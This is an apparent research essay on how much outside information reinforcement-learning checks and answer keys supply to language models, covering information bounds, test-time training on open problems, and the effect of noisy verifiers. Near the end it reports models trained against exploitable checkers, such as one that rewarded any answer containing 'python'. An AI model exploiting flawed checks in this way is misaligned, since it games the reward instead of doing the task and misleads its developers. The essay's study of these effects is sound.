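The left side is the number of bits the trained weights hold about the answers, beyond what the problems reveal. The right side is the uncertainty about the answers before training. The number of rollouts doesn't appear on either side.

Once a rollout has earned a reward, anyone reading the run's log knows the stored answer to that problem and could score every later rollout on it without the key. The later checks still guide training, but they compare the model's text with an answer already in the log.

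A perfect reasoner would have no uncertainty about a mathematics problem with a correct answer key, because the answer follows from the question. A base model can't reason reliably, and how often it gives each answer across samples is a rough measure of its uncertainty.

Short answers limit how much outside information the checks can supply. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it holds at most 10 bits. The answer key for 1,000 such problems holds at most 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. The answer to a multiple-choice question with four options holds at most 2 bits.

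### Four bits and a doubled score

The base model gave the wind problem's stored answer, 12.8, in 8 of the 128 samples that Wang and colleagues drew. That is one in 16, so the answer's surprisal is 4 bits. Training against this answer raised the model's MATH500 score from 36.0 to 74.0.

Strictly, the ceiling is an average over possible answers, while 4 bits is the surprisal of the stored answer alone. The sampled frequencies give an entropy between 1.5 and 3 bits, depending on how many different answers the model gave in the remaining samples.

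The correct value, 12.7, supplies even less outside information. The model gave 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8 percent of the samples, a surprisal of 0.8 bits. Training with 12.7 worked about as well as training with 12.8, which supplies 4 bits.

Four bits are far too few to describe how to solve the extra 190 test problems that the trained model got right, but they can select among things the model already does, such as finishing its answers and carrying a calculation through. The four-bit ceiling therefore supports the view that most of this gain came from the pretrained model. It doesn't limit how much the score can rise, since a small amount of information can cause a large change in behavior.

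### What the ceiling leaves out

The formula takes the problem's text as given, but the text affects training. Cutting the wind problem down to its last step lowered the gain, although the stored answer stayed the same. The formula also takes the checking program as given, but the program's rule that answers must appear in a box is outside information too. Rewarding readable answers alone produced much of the gain.

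Picking one of 1,209 problems after a training run on the whole set can add up to 10.2 bits of information about the set's answers. Choosing the best of 100 checkpoints by their benchmark scores can add another 6.6 bits about the benchmark answers, which is more than the stored answer supplied. Together, these choices and the stored answer supply only about 21 bits.

Tests for code can hold much more information than a single numeric answer because a suite contains many inputs and expected outputs. Each check can also return more than one bit. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), for example, each programming problem has three tests and the reward is the share that a program passes, so the four possible scores carry up to 2 bits per rollout. A fixed suite still limits the total information that the checks can supply.

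### Why count one bit per attempt?

*LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and coworkers at Thinking Machines, 2025) counts the information differently, by testing how many weights reinforcement learning needs to change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. At LoRA's smallest setting, which adds about 3 million weights to Llama-3.1-8B, the model learned mathematics as well as it did when all its weights were trained.

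Their explanation is that each attempt supplies about one bit. The update from one rollout is the product of two things:

- a direction that makes the rollout more probable, which depends only on the model and the text it wrote;
- the advantage, a single number that depends on the reward.

The update gets information about the unknown reward rule only through the advantage, so it can't carry more of that information than the advantage does. If the reward is either right or wrong, that is roughly one bit per attempt. Their run on about 10,000 MATH problems with 32 attempts each comes to 320,000 bits, and they put DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts at 5.3 million bits.

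An answer key with 10,000 answers of at most 10 bits each holds at most 100,000 bits, less than a third of the 320,000. For the wind problem, the two totals are 4 bits and 1.9 million bits. Both totals are upper limits, so the lower one applies.

The gap arises because the one-bit limit applies to each attempt separately, given everything that happened earlier in training. Once earlier attempts have revealed the stored answer, the next reward adds no information about it. The advantages still vary because some rollouts succeed and others fail, so a total that adds one bit per attempt keeps growing and counts the same answer many times.

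Thinking Machines needed only the looser limit, because even 320,000 bits would fit easily into 3 million parameters. Schulman and his coworkers call this limit an upper bound and note that it may apply only to policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO.

By either count, a rollout supplies very little information per token. Thinking Machines estimates that when rollouts run to thousands of tokens, they supply roughly a thousandth of the information per token that supervised learning absorbs. For comparison, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that GPT-4's weights have room for about 3 bits per token of training text.

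### When nobody has the answer

The ceiling depends on a short key that determines every reward. The chemist looking for a binding molecule has no such key, and the result for one molecule doesn't determine the result for the next. The unknown is the list of outcomes for every molecule the model might propose, which is far too long to limit a run in practice.

Each pass-or-fail test can then add up to

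$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where *p* is the chance of success, judged from everything measured so far. Over a run, these amounts add up for as long as the candidates are new and their results remain uncertain. Repeating an exact test on the same candidate adds nothing.

The last column below gives the price per bit if each test costs 100 dollars.

| Chance of success | Bits per test, at most | Price per bit |
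|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 100 dollars |
| 10% | 0.47 | 210 dollars |
| 1% | 0.081 | 1,240 dollars |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 8,800 dollars |

When successes are rare, each test provides little information because the result is nearly always the expected failure. The essay *bits per sample* similarly argues that, for most of training, reinforcement learning in general yields far less information per sample than supervised learning. A base model that proposes better candidates raises *p*, so each test provides more information, at least until successes outnumber failures.

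The wind run used 1.9 million checks, which would cost $19,000 at one cent each or $190 million at $100 each. Stopping at step 60, after most of the MATH500 gain, would reduce the cost at $100 per check to $6.1 million.

Storing and reusing test results would save far more on that problem. The 128 samples contained at most 41 different answers, so testing each answer once would cost no more than 4,100 dollars. Reusing results would save little in a search for new molecules or programs, because two long designs are rarely identical.

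### Training on one open problem

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one unsolved problem at a time. Their method, TTT-Discover, is meant to find just one solution better than any known before, rather than to produce a generally better model.

They used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and trained it with LoRA for 50 steps. Each step has four parts:

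1. The program picks eight starting points from a store of earlier solutions, favoring those that led to the best results but also trying neglected ones.
2. The model writes 64 attempts from each starting point.
3. The program measures all 512 attempts and adds them to the store.
4. It updates the model, giving most weight to the best attempts.

The last part replaces the usual goal of a high average reward. If the fastest known program takes 2,000 microseconds, one that takes 1,900 would set a record but count for only slightly more in an average. TTT-Discover weights an attempt with reward *R* by *e*^(βR). With β at 20, an attempt that scores 1.1 gets 7.4 times the weight of one that scores 1.0. TTT-Discover adjusts β for each starting point, because a fixed value made training unstable early on or too weak later.

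A run of 25,600 attempts on Tinker, a rented training service, costs about 500 dollars, or about 2 cents per attempt. If checking each attempt cost 100 dollars, the checks alone would cost 2.56 million dollars.

The table compares the results with the best earlier ones and with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without training.

| Task | Better | Best human | Best earlier AI | 25,600 attempts, no training | TTT-Discover |
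|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem, upper bound | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality, upper bound | Lower | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality, lower bound | Higher | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Matrix program on an H100 chip, microseconds | Lower | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
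| Net-design programming contest, score | Higher | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from cell data, score | Higher | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover set a new record on five of these six tasks and fell short on the second autocorrelation inequality. It also matched the best known results in packing circles into a square. In the programming contest, it started from an earlier AI system's solution that would have placed fifth.

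Training wasn't always necessary for a record. On the Erdős problem, independent attempts beat the earlier bound. On the cell data, OpenEvolve, a search program that leaves the weights unchanged, scored 0.70, almost as high as TTT-Discover, with the same number of attempts. OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many responses were cut off, so a better-adapted search might have scored higher.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the matrix program to separate the effect of training from the effect of reusing earlier solutions. Each figure below is the runtime, in microseconds, of the fastest program from a run, and all runs were the same size.

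| Weights | Starting from earlier solutions | Starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2,061 | 5,352 |
| Trained for average reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| Trained to favor the best attempts | 1,203 | 5,274 |

Reusing solutions made the larger difference. Ordinary reinforcement learning added almost nothing on this problem, with or without reuse. Training to favor the best attempts cut the time by another 42 percent, but only when combined with reuse. That combination was the only one in the table to beat the human record of 1,371.

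The method depends on rewards that vary continuously. If attempts at an open problem could only be scored as solved or not solved, every early attempt would fail, and the model would have nothing to learn from. Yuksekgonul and colleagues name problems with rare or pass-or-fail rewards as the most important direction for future work.

These tasks also show a limit of counting bits. In the mathematics tasks, the program calculates the score directly from the attempt, so anyone with the problem statement and a computer could get the same number. Such a check supplies no outside information, but it can still lead to a new result because it performs a calculation that nobody has done before. Timing a program on a chip does supply outside information, because the result depends on how the hardware behaves.

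### Checks that need hardware or experiments

The matrix program is a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. Each of the 25,600 attempts at this one problem had to be tested for correctness and, if it passed, timed on a real chip. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran the timings on a separate cloud service, so the 500 dollars for Tinker doesn't appear to include their cost.

They saved on hardware by timing kernels only on Nvidia's H100 chip during training. The best kernel also beat the top human entries on three other chips, including one made by AMD. This approach worked less well on a second kernel problem, which was meant for the AMD chip. They couldn't rent enough AMD chips, so they trained with timings from Nvidia's H200 and used an AMD chip only to choose among the finished kernels. None of the chosen kernels was significantly faster than the best human one.

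Even in mathematics, a check can be slow. The code for each attempt could take up to 10 minutes, so a full run could take up to 4,270 hours of execution time, though many programs can execute at once.

In the cell-data task, the program scored every attempt against data from one existing set of pancreas cells, so the checks needed no new experiments. The researchers tested the best method on two other sets. A sequencing run, which measures gene activity in individual cells, costs thousands of dollars. Even at 1,000 dollars each, a new run for each of the 25,600 checks would have cost 25.6 million dollars.

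Reusing a fixed set of measurements again limits how much outside information the checks can supply, because the set contains only so much. A method can also improve its score without becoming more useful. Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that their benchmark result doesn't guarantee biological validity, and an outside expert who reviewed it called for tests on other biological tasks.

### How many more checks does noise require?

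Measurements and tests make mistakes. Suppose a check accepts a share *f* of wrong answers and rejects a share *m* of right ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that the average reward for a right answer then exceeds the average for a wrong one by

$$J = 1 - f - m$$

*J* is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for a coin toss. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a model of GRPO in which learning slows as *J* falls but reaches the same final result, as long as *J* stays above zero. With a *J* of 0.5, the model predicts that training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect check.

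Twice as many checks may be too few, because that prediction ignores the randomness of small samples. Cai and colleagues describe a way to correct the average reward by subtracting *f* and dividing by *J*. With a *J* of 0.5, this quadruples the variance of the rewards, so averaging out the noise takes about four times as many checks. Information theory suggests a similar figure of about five times as many, because a check that is wrong 25 percent of the time in both directions carries at most 0.19 bits of information instead of 1.

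Rad and colleagues tested the effect by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 programming problems and flipping some of the check results at random. Training made two passes over the problems with 8 rollouts per problem each time, for a total of about 164,000 checks. The untrained model solved 12.8 percent of the held-out problems. The last column is calculated from the gains.

| *J* | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Solved after training | Share of the gain from perfect checks |
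|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | *100%* |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | *73%* |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | *40%* |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | *23%* |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | *8%* |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | – |

For the same number of checks, the gain was roughly proportional to *J*. Accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. None of the noisy runs caught up with the run on perfect checks before training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show whether they eventually would, or how many extra checks they would need.

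The same error rate can lower scores more or less depending on how the errors are distributed. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 374 programming problems. When they reversed the results of whole groups 20 percent of the time, the average score stayed within 1 point of the clean runs, though given the uncertainty the loss could be as large as 2.9 points. Reversing individual results only 10 percent of the time lowered the best score by 3.6 points. This is likely because, when all eight rollouts in a group succeed, flipping every result produces no training signal, but flipping just one makes GRPO strongly penalize a correct answer.

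Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so the errors could average out over a run. But a wrong answer in a stored key is wrong on every visit, and more checks against that key can't correct it. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that earlier studies overstated robustness to noise, partly because some supposedly wrong training answers were correct.

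Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors the model can exploit may stop it or reverse it. They report error rates from one study on MATH500:

- a rule-based program rejected 10.4 percent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, a *J* of about 0.90;
- a language model acting as judge rejected 16.2 percent of right answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones, a *J* of about 0.50.

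The judge's errors may do far more harm than the doubling in Rad and colleagues' model, because they aren't random. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker accepted any response containing the word "python". The model trained with it solved 0.6 percent of problems, compared with 85.6 percent for one trained with a clean checker. By contrast, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that a model trained with incomplete code tests didn't learn to exploit the gaps, although close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs.

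A laboratory could have the same problem if its binding test came back positive for any fluorescent molecule. With more such tests, the model would only learn to propose fluorescent molecules. Occasional trusted checks help, but Gupta and Joshi report that in one experiment they were needed every second step to prevent a collapse. Where training had only stalled, every tenth step was enough to restart progress. In a run of 1.9 million checks, at 100 dollars per trusted check, using them every second step would cost 95 million dollars, and every tenth step 19 million.
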